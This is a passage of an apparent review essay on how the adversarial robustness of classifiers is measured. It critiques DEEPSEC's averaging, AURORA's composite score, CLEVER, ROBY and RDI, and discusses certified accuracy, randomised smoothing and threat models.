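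The averages also mixed threat models. According to Carlini, a robustness of 60% in DEEPSEC's tables meant that an attacker would fail 60% of the time if they picked a distance at random, with a 50% chance of ℓ∞, 45% of ℓ2 and 5% of ℓ0, and then picked a random attack designed for that distance. No real attacker would choose attacks this way, and the odds of each distance depend only on how many attacks of each kind the researchers included.

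A more basic problem was that DEEPSEC built its adversarial examples against an undefended network and then showed the same images to each defended network, so it tested only transfer attacks. Carlini had raised this in February 2019 on the platform's public issue tracker, under the heading *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*. He compared the defences to a computer that stores the bytes of each number in an unusual order. Existing malware would fail on that computer, but only because it was written for a different one.

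Testing only the examples that had fooled the undefended network also made some attacks impossible to compare. LLC takes a single step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, and ILLC is a stronger version that takes many steps. Against a network with PGD adversarial training, DEEPSEC's figures implied a success rate of 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC, so the weaker attack looked more than twice as effective.

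But LLC had fooled the undefended network on only 134 of 1,000 images, while ILLC had fooled it on all 1,000. LLC's 39% is therefore about 52 images and ILLC's 16.3% is 163, so ILLC had about three times as many known successes from the same 1,000 images. Some of the other 866 LLC examples might also have fooled the defended network, but DEEPSEC didn't report results for them.

DEEPSEC also reported no measure of random variation. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of FGSM, a simple one-step attack, 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. With that much variation, two runs would differ by about 10 points or more roughly a third of the time. Drawing a new random sample of 1,000 images for each run would account for a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. According to Carlini, the attack code was faulty. His own version reached 66%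 on the same network, compared with DEEPSEC's published 30.4%. Attacks without such faults may vary less, but many of the small differences in DEEPSEC's tables could be noise.

Some of the perturbation budgets were too large to test robustness. DEEPSEC used ℓ∞ budgets of up to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no longer has a true label.

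### The DEEPSEC researchers' reply

The DEEPSEC researchers replied on the issue tracker that they had stated their assumptions at the start of the paper's second section. They assume an attacker who knows the original network fully but doesn't know that it has a defence. They took Carlini to be demanding a fully adaptive attack for every defence, and objected that such attacks depend heavily on the attacker's skill and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. They added that users could run the platform's attacks on most of the defended networks by swapping in a different model file.

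Carlini replied in March 2019 that they disagreed fundamentally about what a security evaluation is. He asked them to at least state the limitation wherever they drew general conclusions, for instance by saying that most defences resist "transfer-only attacks". He said a speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

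The researchers were right that nobody can prove an adaptive attack is the best one. But running the same standard attacks directly on every defended network, as AutoAttack did a year later, is an option between a custom attack for each defence and a pure transfer test. The reply also doesn't address the averaging, which would have been misleading even if DEEPSEC had attacked each defence directly. DEEPSEC's code had not changed since 21 May 2019 when Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, last checked it in August 2024.

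### AURORA's composite score

Some recent tools go further than DEEPSEC and combine different metrics, as well as different attacks, into one score. AURORA, the tool for tabular data from Silva and colleagues, computes

score = 100 − (DAASR + DAMR + AD) / 3

DAASR is the success rate of targeted attacks, and DAMR is the rate at which predictions change. The "DA" in both stands for "distance-adjusted", because AURORA reduces these rates when the altered records are implausible. AD is attack deterioration, the relative fall from clean to adversarial accuracy. A score of 20 or less means "not robust", 61 to 80 means "robust", and above 80 means "very robust".

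The adjustment is useful because an attack can produce records that no real connection would. In a table of network connections, the connection's state is usually stored as a row of 0s with a single 1 marking the current state. HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, put values as high as 247,739 into these positions. A detector that mislabels such a record hasn't failed in a way that an attacker could exploit.

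AURORA measures how far a record has moved by combining the change in its numerical fields with the number of changed positions in its categorical ones. It adds a penalty for invalid values and compares the result with a threshold:

T = 2C + sum of |median| over the numerical fields

C is the number of categorical fields. Each counts twice because a change of category switches one position off and another on. Let x be the distance beyond the threshold. AURORA multiplies the attack's rates by

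- 1 if x = 0,
- 1 − 0.9x/T if x is between 0 and T,
- T / (20(x − T/2)) if x is greater than T.

With a threshold of 4, an attack keeps its full prediction change rate up to a distance of 4, 55% of that rate at a distance of 6, and 10% at 8. HopSkipJump's distance was about 147, so this adjustment cut its rate from 81.8% to 0.12%. A version that repaired each record to make it valid changed 42.9% of the predictions, and the adjustment did not reduce that rate.

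However, the threshold allows some unrealistic records. The intrusion detector used two categorical fields, protocol and connection state, and both could change in a record without any reduction. AURORA checks each field separately, so it can miss a protocol paired with a state that the protocol never produces. Silva and colleagues suggest adding rules about dependencies between fields in future work.

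The case study tested a detector with 99.3% clean accuracy on the sample. It computed a "standard" score, which averages over the attacks, and a "worst-case" score, which uses the most effective attack for each component.

| Attacks used | Standard score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that produce valid records | 65 | 13 |
| The original attacks, without constraints | 83 | 73 |

The same detector is "robust" by one score and "not robust" by another, and most of the gap between 65 and 13 comes from averaging in attacks that failed. One of them, ZOO, changed no predictions. Leaving it out would lower the standard score from 65 to about 54 without any change to the detector, and adding more ineffective attacks would raise the score again. Carlini found the same fault in DEEPSEC, and the worst-case score largely avoids it.

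The worst-case score of 73 with unconstrained attacks has a different cause. After adjustment, the targeted success rate was 0.14% and the prediction change rate was 0.12%, but attack deterioration was still 81.07%. Silva and colleagues don't adjust deterioration because it depends on the clean records as well as the altered ones, so the 73 combines adjusted and unadjusted components. The score would have been 12 with no adjustment and almost 100 with all three components adjusted. When the first two components are close to zero, deterioration alone can't bring the score below 67, so any detector tested only with absurd records will count as at least "robust". Silva and colleagues present the result as a warning that users can misjudge a model if they test it with unsuitable attacks.

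### What equal weights assume

Averaging the three components treats them as equally important and as measures of separate things. In the case study, the unadjusted prediction change rate and attack deterioration never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points. This is expected when clean accuracy is close to 100%, because nearly every changed prediction is then a lost correct answer. The average therefore gives about two thirds of its weight to general errors and one third to errors in the direction the attacker wanted.

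The weights made little difference to this detector's worst-case score with valid records. The components were 84.5%, 89.2% and 88.6%, so any weights would have given a score between 10 and 16. The weights could matter a great deal in other cases. Suppose three quarters of a test set is hostile traffic, and two detectors label every record correctly before an attack. The attack makes the first detector label 60% of the hostile records as harmless. It makes the second detector mistake every hostile record for another type of hostile traffic, but never for harmless traffic.

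| Component | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted success rate (hostile labelled as harmless) | 60% | 0% |
| Prediction change rate | 45% | 75% |
| Attack deterioration | 45% | 75% |
| AURORA score | 50 | 50 |

Both detectors score 50, but the first lets most hostile traffic through and the second raises an alarm every time. Most network operators would much prefer the second.

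### Letting the data choose the weights

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CMMR*, tried to avoid arbitrary weights by calculating the weights from the results. Their method gives more weight to metrics whose values vary more across the tested settings. It assigned 0.49 to accuracy, 0.12 each to structural similarity, mean squared error and peak signal-to-noise ratio, 0.07 to average ℓ2 distortion, and the remaining 0.08 to a balancing term.

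Three of these metrics measure nearly the same thing. The signal-to-noise ratio is calculated from the maximum pixel value and the mean squared error, which is calculated from the ℓ2 distance. The size of the perturbation therefore counts three times, with a total weight of 0.31. Variation is also a poor guide to importance. If every classifier in a comparison failed completely at every budget, accuracy would hardly vary and would get almost no weight.

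Liu and colleagues cite Carlini's objection to DEEPSEC's averaging, but they give equal weight to four attacks, assuming that a model is equally likely to face each. One of the four is FGSM, which they acknowledge wasn't designed as a strong test of robustness. They report correlations of 0.68 to 0.90 between the combined metric and its five component metrics as evidence that the final score is reliable. A weighted average usually correlates with its components, so these correlations are weak evidence that the score measures robustness.

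*CANARY*, a platform from 2023, computes 26 metrics and submetrics, and its benchmark covers 15 models and 20 attacks. It ranks the models using item response theory, which examiners developed to estimate students' ability from questions of unequal difficulty. Here the models are treated as the students and the test results as the questions. The advantage over a plain average is that surviving an attack that defeats most models can count for more than surviving one that defeats hardly any.

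The method assumes, however, that all the items measure a single underlying trait. People usually want many metrics because they think robustness has several parts that can vary independently, such as resistance to error, confidence and cost. If they are right, the assumption is false, and a model that is strong in one respect and weak in another gets a middling rank that describes neither. The method also assumes that results on different items are independent once ability is taken into account, which is doubtful when several metrics come from the same altered images.

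### Information and repetition

Some of the metrics in these batteries are redundant because they follow from others by simple algebra. The change in clean accuracy is the share of inputs a defence corrects minus the share it causes the classifier to get wrong, so any two of these figures determine the third. Similarly, the relative corruption error in Guo and colleagues' list is the ordinary corruption error minus the clean error rate.

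The confidence metrics overlap most when a classifier has only two classes. If a two-class malware detector gives the wrong class a probability of 80%, it must give the true class 20%, so the noise tolerance is 60 points. Average confidence in the wrong class, average confidence in the true class and noise tolerance can therefore each be calculated from either of the others. With ten classes this isn't always possible, because when the wrong class has a probability of 50%, the second most likely class could have almost as much or far less.

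Confidence also depends on the scale of a network's scores. An altered image might get the scores from the earlier softmax example, with the score of 5 now going to a wrong class. Dividing every score by 10 would leave the predicted label unchanged but cut confidence in the wrong class from 87% to 40% and the noise tolerance from 75 points to 7. The operator who sends doubtful answers to a reviewer needs to know the confidence of the network as deployed, but comparing confidence or noise tolerance across networks is a poor way to tell which one is harder to fool.

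The visibility metrics are informative when an attack looks for the smallest successful change. With a fixed budget, they mostly reflect the limit the researcher set. It can also be unclear whether a higher or lower score is better. Liu and colleagues found that altered images usually had more visible damage on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones, because the adversarially trained networks took larger changes to fool. Rewarding a classifier for clean-looking altered images would therefore penalise it for being harder to attack.

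The most useful additional metrics measure things that accuracy under a strong attack can't: the share of ordinary inputs that a defence newly classifies correctly, the share it newly misclassifies, errors under snow or blur, the time an attack takes, and whether the records it alters could exist. Neuron coverage and neuron sensitivity help with designing tests or repairing a network, but they don't measure how often an attacker succeeds. A composite score adds no information to its components and usually hides some of what they show. For example, the two intrusion detectors both score 50, and only their separate rates show which one lets hostile traffic through.

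## The case for measures that need no attack

Most robustness metrics, including misclassification rates, distortions and confidence scores, describe what a particular attack did to a classifier. They therefore change with the attack and its settings, and reporting more of them doesn't remove that dependence. Some researchers conclude that a robustness metric should describe the classifier alone. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued for this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They objected that adversarial training may teach a network to resist only the attack used to train it, a concern Bastani and colleagues had also raised.

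The other motive is to save computation. Strong attacks run the network many times on every image, and a developer comparing dozens of candidate networks has to repeat the whole test for each.

### CLEVER and the steepest slope

A classifier changes its answer when a rival class's score overtakes the score of the predicted class. Write g(x) for the gap between the two scores on an image x. If a change of size 1 can shrink the gap by at most L, a change of size ‖δ‖ can shrink it by at most L‖δ‖. The gap therefore can't close until

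‖δ‖ ≥ g(x) / L

L, the Lipschitz constant of the gap, is the gap's steepest slope anywhere in the region around the image. The smallest value of g(x)/L over all rival classes is a lower bound on the size of the perturbation needed to change the answer.

With the earlier scores of 5, 3 and 1, the top class leads the others by 2 and 4. If the first gap can shrink by at most 10 per unit of distance and the second by at most 40, closing them takes changes of at least 0.2 and 0.1, so no change smaller than 0.1 can alter the answer. The third-place class sets the limit because its gap is twice as large but can close four times as fast. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the gaps and these rates equally, so the bound stays the same, which is an advantage over the confidence metrics.

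The slope is the length of the gap's gradient, and how to measure that length depends on the distance used for the perturbation. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) gives the general rule that an ℓp perturbation requires the ℓq length of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. An ℓ2 perturbation therefore requires the ℓ2 length, and an ℓ∞ perturbation requires the ℓ1 length.

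Nobody can check the slope at every point around an image with thousands of pixel values. CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, estimates the maximum from random samples:

1. Pick 1,024 random points within a radius R of the image, compute the slope at each and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of L.
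4. Divide the gap by this estimate. If the result is larger than R, use R instead.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a software library that includes CLEVER, explains that the cap is necessary because the estimated slope might not hold further out. CLEVER needs no attack, but it takes a lot of computation. With these settings, it computes 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class.

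Agarwal and colleagues proposed a related score that divides a similar gap by its rate of change in the direction of one particular attack. This avoids searching for the steepest slope, but the score again depends on an attack.

Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER on 11 networks. A true lower bound cannot exceed the size of an adversarial perturbation that an attack has found, and CLEVER's scores usually stayed below that size. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the average ℓ2 score was 0.072, while the average perturbation found by the Carlini–Wagner attack was 0.195.

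CLEVER also had clear failures. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the score exceeded the ℓ2 perturbation found by the Carlini–Wagner attack on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. The supposed lower bound is wrong for those images, because the attack found an adversarial example at a smaller distance. On one CIFAR-10 network, even the average score was too high. With the second most probable class as the target, it was 0.599, while the attack needed an average change of only 0.262.

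CLEVER also disagreed with the attack about which of four MNIST networks was more robust. The table shows average ℓ2 results for untargeted attacks.

| MNIST network | Carlini–Wagner distortion | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, with defensive distillation (retraining on the network's own output probabilities) | 1.548 | 0.865 |
| Convolutional, no defence | 1.500 | 0.721 |
| Convolutional, with bounded ReLU (a cap on each unit's output) | 1.337 | 0.833 |
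| Fully connected, no defence | 1.113 | 0.819 |

The undefended convolutional network ranks second by the attack and last by CLEVER. Weng and colleagues took the defended networks' higher CLEVER scores as a sign that the defences worked, but the attack needed smaller changes once the network had a bounded ReLU. Neither column settles whether the defences worked, since the attack gives only upper bounds and CLEVER gives only estimates.

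### Gradient masking and the reply

Goodfellow's (2018) basic objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* is that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample places a staircase function in front of an ordinary network to round each pixel value to one of about 255 levels. The rounding hardly affects the network's outputs or its vulnerability to attack, because computers already store images with 256 levels. But a staircase is flat everywhere except at the jumps, and random samples almost never land on a jump, so CLEVER would find a slope of zero and rate the network as extremely robust.

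A staircase violates CLEVER's assumption that the slope is bounded. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which satisfies the assumption. Narrowing the ramps can make it as unlikely as desired that any sample lands on one. He added that computer rounding errors can produce the same effect unintentionally, and that CLEVER gives no warning when they do.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that they had designed CLEVER for people who know how the network processes its input. Such a user can run the staircase normally but ignore it when computing gradients, because its output is almost the same as its input. RobustBench's evaluators later treated MeanSparse similarly. CLEVER also uses the raw scores instead of the softmax probabilities, so it avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients.

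They tested this remedy on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two components that block gradients, and neither component made the network look more robust. For the second most probable class, the average score was 0.142 for the original network, 0.102 with coarse rounding of the colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

The reply deals with the staircase but does not answer the wider objection. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about the masking might be able to work around it, and he was concerned about masking that nobody has noticed. Anyone running an attack can use the same workaround, so it gives CLEVER no advantage. Even an attack that performs badly errs in a known direction, because any adversarial example it finds gives an upper bound on the minimum distortion, whereas a CLEVER score can fall above or below the true minimum.

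### ROBY and RDI: how well the classes separate

Other measures use the network's internal features. Before it assigns a label, a network converts each image into a list of numbers called a feature vector, and images with the same predicted label tend to have vectors close together. ROBY and RDI are both based on the assumption that a network is harder to fool when these groups of vectors are tight and far apart.

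Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, compute a score for every pair of classes i and j:

ROBY(i, j) = FSA(i) + FSA(j) − FSD(i, j)

FSA(i) is the average distance between the vectors of class i and their centre, and FSD(i, j) is the distance between the two centres. The final score is the average over all pairs, and a lower score means a more robust network. (The printed formula for FSA subtracts the distance from 1, which would reward loose groups, but the algorithm in the same paper uses the plain distance.)

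*RDI* criticises ROBY for rescaling the distances within each network so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Distances of 1, 2 and 3 in one network and 10, 20 and 30 in another would both become 0, 0.5 and 1, which makes the networks hard to compare. The number of class pairs also grows quickly, from 45 with ten classes to 19,900 with 200.

RDI, the Robustness Difference Index, needs neither pairs nor rescaling. IntraD is the average distance from a vector to the centre of its class, averaged over the classes. InterD is the average distance from a class centre to the centre of all the class centres. Then

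RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a more robust network. It groups images by predicted label, so it needs no true labels but can't measure whether the predictions are correct.

A small example shows how RDI is calculated and how it can rise without any gain in robustness. Suppose a classifier sorts images into dark and bright using only their average brightness, with the boundary at 0.5. Four test images have values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The class centres are 0.2 and 0.8, and the overall centre is 0.5, so IntraD is 0.1, InterD is 0.3 and RDI is 0.67. If we then add a step that turns every value below 0.5 into 0 and every other value into 1, IntraD falls to 0 and RDI rises to its maximum of 1. The classifier still gives every possible image the same answer as before, so it is exactly as easy to fool.

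RDI measures distances between features, while an attacker's budget limits changes to pixels. Relating the two requires knowing how fast the features change as the pixels change. RDI leaves this rate out, though it is close to what CLEVER tries to estimate. The omission would matter more if developers built the metric into training, as *RDI* suggests, because a network could then learn to raise its score without moving its decision boundary.

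### Validation by agreement with attacks

Since neither formula guarantees anything about the minimum perturbation, the case for both metrics rests on experiments that compare them with attack results.

| | ROBY | RDI |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 | The same three, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) and recordings of spoken commands |
| Networks per dataset | 10 | 5 to 7 |
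| Attacks on images | PGD | Average of PGD, RFGSM (another gradient-based attack), Carlini–Wagner and Square Attack |
| Agreement with attack success rate | Correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 | Identical order on all six datasets |
| Average computing time | 0.2 seconds, against 16 to 31 for PGD | 4.4 seconds, against 133 for PGD |

ROBY's agreement with attack results did not hold in a second test. *RDI* lists ROBY scores for its own networks, and these match the order from the attacks for only 7 of the 15 pairs of MNIST networks and 8 of the 15 pairs of CIFAR-10 networks, about as many as would match by chance.

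The original ROBY results already gave reason for caution. On CIFAR-10, where a lower ROBY score means a more robust network, an undefended ResNet-101 scored 0.209 and its adversarially trained version scored 0.206, hardly any better. The other nine adversarially trained networks scored between 0.308 and 0.600, so ROBY rated the undefended network as more robust than all nine. That is hard to believe, given that strong attacks can reduce an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to zero. Chen and colleagues correctly reported that adversarial training improved nearly every network's score, but the improvements were often tiny compared with the differences between network designs.

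RDI's perfect agreement is less impressive because the attacks behind it were weak. On CIFAR-10, the PGD attack had a budget of 0.1, more than three times the usual 8/255, but it took only ten steps of 0.0025. It could therefore move each pixel value by at most a quarter of the budget from its starting point. The six undefended networks kept between 9% and 27% accuracy. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, beat PGD on all six, even with only 200 queries instead of the 5,000 used in AutoAttack. A properly run attack with such a large budget would probably have reduced all six networks to almost zero accuracy, leaving no ranking for RDI to match.

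In a better test, Talluri later compared RDI with full AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of at least 0.81, which means they ordered about nine in ten pairs of networks the same way, or more. That is enough agreement to screen out weak candidates before running a compute-heavy attack, but not to separate the top entries on a leaderboard.

Even perfect agreement with an attack would not show that an attack-independent metric is more trustworthy than the attack. If the attack overstates the robustness of some networks, a metric that overstates it too will correlate highly with the attack. The network that kept 79.67% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy kept only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. A study that validated a new metric against the first attack would have counted it as a success if the metric ranked this network far above its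 rivals. When the metric and the attack disagree, their correlation gives no reason to believe the metric. This kind of validation can show only that a metric is a fast substitute for a particular attack.

### What certified accuracy proves and costs

Certified accuracy needs no such validation, because it counts only images whose robustness has been proved. The simplest verifiers use interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker could give it and computes the resulting ranges layer by layer.

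Take an image with two pixels, both 0.5, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Each pixel then lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose the network computes

a = x₁ + x₂ and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the correct class leads its only rival by a − 4.5b. IBP finds that a lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and b between 0 and 0.2. In the worst case, the lead would be 0.8 − 4.5 × 0.2 = −0.1, so IBP can't certify the image. But a is lowest when both pixels are 0.4, while b is highest when the first is 0.6 and the second is 0.4, and no image can meet both conditions. The smallest lead the attacker can actually achieve is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. The image is safe, and IBP fails to prove it.

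This slack tends to build up from layer to layer, so IBP may prove little about an ordinary deep network. More exact verifiers can take too long. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) notes that adversarially trained networks resist attacks well but remain hard to verify. Researchers therefore use certified training, which penalises a network for the worst outcome that the intervals allow. This makes proofs easier but usually lowers clean accuracy.

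Certified training methods have settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers have reported only one combination, often chosen by hand. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched the settings automatically and compared the methods over the whole range of trade-offs. They often found better settings than the published ones, and recent progress turned out to be smaller than earlier papers had suggested. No method was best across the whole range; SABR generally did best at high clean accuracy, while MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. A proof removes doubt about the attack, but a comparison of training methods can still be wrong if one was tuned better.

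Randomised smoothing is a different route to a proof, and it works by changing the classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each and answers with the label that the original network gives most often. If that label wins a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, no ℓ2 change smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

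Since nobody can try every noisy copy, p has to be a cautious estimate. With σ = 0.25 and 200 copies that all get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.966, which guarantees a radius of 0.46. With 10,000 unanimous copies, the guaranteed radius for the same classifier is 0.80. The guarantee is statistical, and it covers the voting classifier but not the original network.

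Certified accuracy, too, therefore depends on the verifier as well as the classifier. In the earlier MNIST example, adding a second verifier raised the certified share from 22% to 36% without changing the network. Verifiers can also contain mistakes, and Talluri cites a test suite, SoundnessBench, that exposed bugs in three established ones.

### Bracketing the true value

A classifier's true robust accuracy lies between the lower bound given by certification and the upper bound given by an attack. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports both bounds for a text classifier built on Mamba, a type of network that reads a sequence step by step. With ordinary training, the classifier labelled 85% to 88.5% of unaltered documents correctly, depending on the training run. Its accuracy fell to 50.5% to 53.5% when an attacker could substitute words, and interval bound propagation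 certified none of the documents. The true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 50%.

The lower figure alone would make the classifier look useless under attack, and the upper figure alone would hide how little anyone has proved.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be very small when developers have trained a network for verification. For example, the certified accuracy of one RobustBench network is only 0.4 points below its AutoAttack score.

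Certified accuracy and robustness under attack bracket the true value only if both refer to the same inputs, distance and budget. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports robustness under attack up to 30 percentage points above certified accuracy, with 200 noisy copies per input. It attributes the gap to the small number of copies, but also notes that the two figures measure different things. The attack figure covers only inputs that the classifier initially got right, while the certified figure covers all of them. The attack also had an ℓ∞ budget, whereas the certificate used the same number as an ℓ2 radius.

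Upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy can settle some comparisons permanently. The certified network on RobustBench's list has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the network trained with bilateral adversarial training to 29.35% at the same budget, so that network's robust accuracy can't be higher than 29.35%. The certified network is therefore more robust at this budget.

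Most comparisons are less clear. An LSTM, an older type of text classifier, kept 61.5% accuracy under the attack that left the Mamba classifier with 50.5% to 53.5%. Proving that the LSTM is more robust would require certifying it on more documents than the Mamba classifier still classified correctly under attack.

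## The case for choosing the metric from the attacker and the use

Even a proof of robustness covers only the changes the threat model permits. If real attackers would make other changes, or would gain nothing from the errors the metric counts, an operator may learn little about their actual risk from a correct score. Some researchers therefore argue that no metric is neutral, and that choosing one should start with who might attack the classifier and what harm an error would do.

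Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give three common reasons for testing a classifier: to stop a real attacker, to find rare failures that random testing would miss, and to measure how far machines fall short of people. Someone who protects a spam filter from outsiders needs a different test from someone who wants to know how badly a self-driving car's vision could fail. Carlini and colleagues therefore do not prescribe one evaluation for every case.

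Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, are blunter. They argue that most papers on defences study toy games unconnected to any specific security concern. They sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody could notice | None found |
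| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A banned visitor in disguise, walking past cameras and guards |
| Any input that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make an unnoticeable change, and they couldn't find one. Subtlety often helps, but an attacker who fails with a subtle change can usually try an obvious one. Yet well over fifty papers used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random test image and may make only a small ℓp change to it.

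Adversarial accuracy and average distortion normally follow those rules, and they also treat all wrong labels alike. Many attackers gain only from particular errors. *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a 2018 overview of the field, gives the example of an intruder at a secure building, who needs the face recognition system to do more than get their identity wrong.

### Changes that an ℓp distance gets wrong

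If an MNIST image shows a 1 as a white line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall on a black background, moving the line one pixel to the right turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white. The image still shows a 1, but the change has an ℓ0 size of 40, an ℓ2 size of 6.3 and an ℓ∞ size of 1, the largest possible. Rotating the line slightly has a similar effect.

A smaller change can alter the true label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. An ℓ0 budget of 20 would therefore allow this change, even though it alters the label, while ruling out the harmless shift.

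To measure how often this happens, they altered MNIST test images to resemble digits of another class and asked people to label the results. An alteration succeeded if more than 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, automatic alterations succeeded on 37% of images and manual ones on 88%.

One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at that budget. Its labels matched those of the human labellers on 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of those altered by hand. A network that never changed its answer would score about the same, since people kept the original label on 63% and 12% of the images, respectively. The certificate was mathematically valid, but under it the network counted as correct when it called an image a 3 after the image had become a 5.

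A budget of 0.4 is very large. At 0.3, the automatic alterations changed people's labels on 21% of images and the manual ones on 26%. Researchers use much smaller budgets on photographs, and earlier work judged those budgets small enough to keep the classes apart, so the objection is weaker there. However, shrinking the budget excludes even more of the harmless shifts and rotations.

An attacker can also get around the budget by changing the background of an image. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, using two attacks that left the digits readable. In the first, they changed only pixels well away from the digit, with no limit on the size of the change, and accuracy fell to zero. In the second, they drew a line across each image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the network, and the median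 number of attempts before an error was six.

### Looking for a better distance

Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a distance that matches human judgement, which would solve the problem, is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If every image were closer, under some distance, to all images with the same true label than to any image with a different one, we could classify without error by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example. Gilmer and colleagues note that some of the best measures of perceptual similarity use neural networks, which are the kind of system being tested.

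Another approach keeps the ordinary distance but restricts which perturbed inputs the attacker may use. In *Proper measure for adversarial robustness*, Kim (2020) argued that standard adversarial accuracy can favour classifiers that ignore real differences between classes, and proposed "genuine adversarial accuracy" as a replacement. A later version, *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020), illustrates the problem with data points at (1, 1) and (2, 1) that belong to different classes.

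With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the attacker can move either point onto the other. A classifier with its boundary halfway between them labels both correctly, but its adversarial accuracy is zero. A classifier that gives every input the first label gets one point wrong, but its adversarial accuracy is 50%.

Kim and colleagues remove this conflict by requiring the attacker to stay closer to the starting point than to any other data point, as well as within the budget. The halfway classifier then scores 100%. But they also proved that, with an unlimited budget, the best classifier on the training data is the one that copies the label of the nearest training example. With a very large budget, their metric therefore measures agreement with that classifier. The metric still depends on the chosen distance, so a pixel distance that puts a shifted 1 nearest to a 7 would score the wrong answer as correct.

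If someone can't identify the right distance, training a classifier to be robust under all the plausible ones can be far harder than preparing for one known distance, as Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) show in *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*. In a simplified version of their construction, each input contains three encrypted copies of its label, and each copy needs its own very long key. The distance determines which copy the attacker can change.

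If the developer knows the distance before training, the classifier can store the key to a copy that the attacker can't change. If the attacker picks the distance after training, a classifier with only one key fails, because the attacker replaces the copy it reads. A classifier with all three keys can read every copy and take a majority vote, but it needs three times the storage.

The full theorem uses n copies instead of three. Under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, a model of size ℓ is enough if the distance is known in advance, but an attacker who chooses the distance later can fool every efficient classifier smaller than n/2 × ℓ. With n = 10,000, that threshold is 5,000 times ℓ. Döttling and colleagues built the problem to have this property, so the theorem doesn't show that photographs behave the same way. It does rule out a general guarantee that robustness under one distance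 can be extended to the others without a large increase in model size.

Measures of image quality might at least help testers choose a varied set of attacks. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024), in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, tried to group 12 attacks by how they alter an image, so that a tester could run one from each group. They used the four ℓp distances and eight quality measures, including one of how well an altered image preserves visual information. For each of two CIFAR-10 networks, they made 22,200 altered images from 100 originals.

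Puccetti and colleagues grouped attacks that altered images similarly, had similar success rates, and were about equally easy for two detectors to spot. Only the Boundary attack and HopSkipJump, which use similar methods, matched consistently on both networks. The researchers concluded that dropping any attack from a test is risky. The experiment used only 100 original images, so it can't rule out better groupings, but it doesn't support replacing a varied set of attacks with a few chosen by image quality.

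### The worst change or the share of harmful changes

Adversarial accuracy takes the worst case for each image, then averages over all images. A defence that removes 99% of the harmful changes around every image still scores zero, because the attacker needs only one. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, argue that the metric therefore hides real differences between defences.

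How much the share matters depends on how the changes arise and how many attempts the attacker gets. If a share q of random changes causes an error, the chance of at least one error in t independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^t

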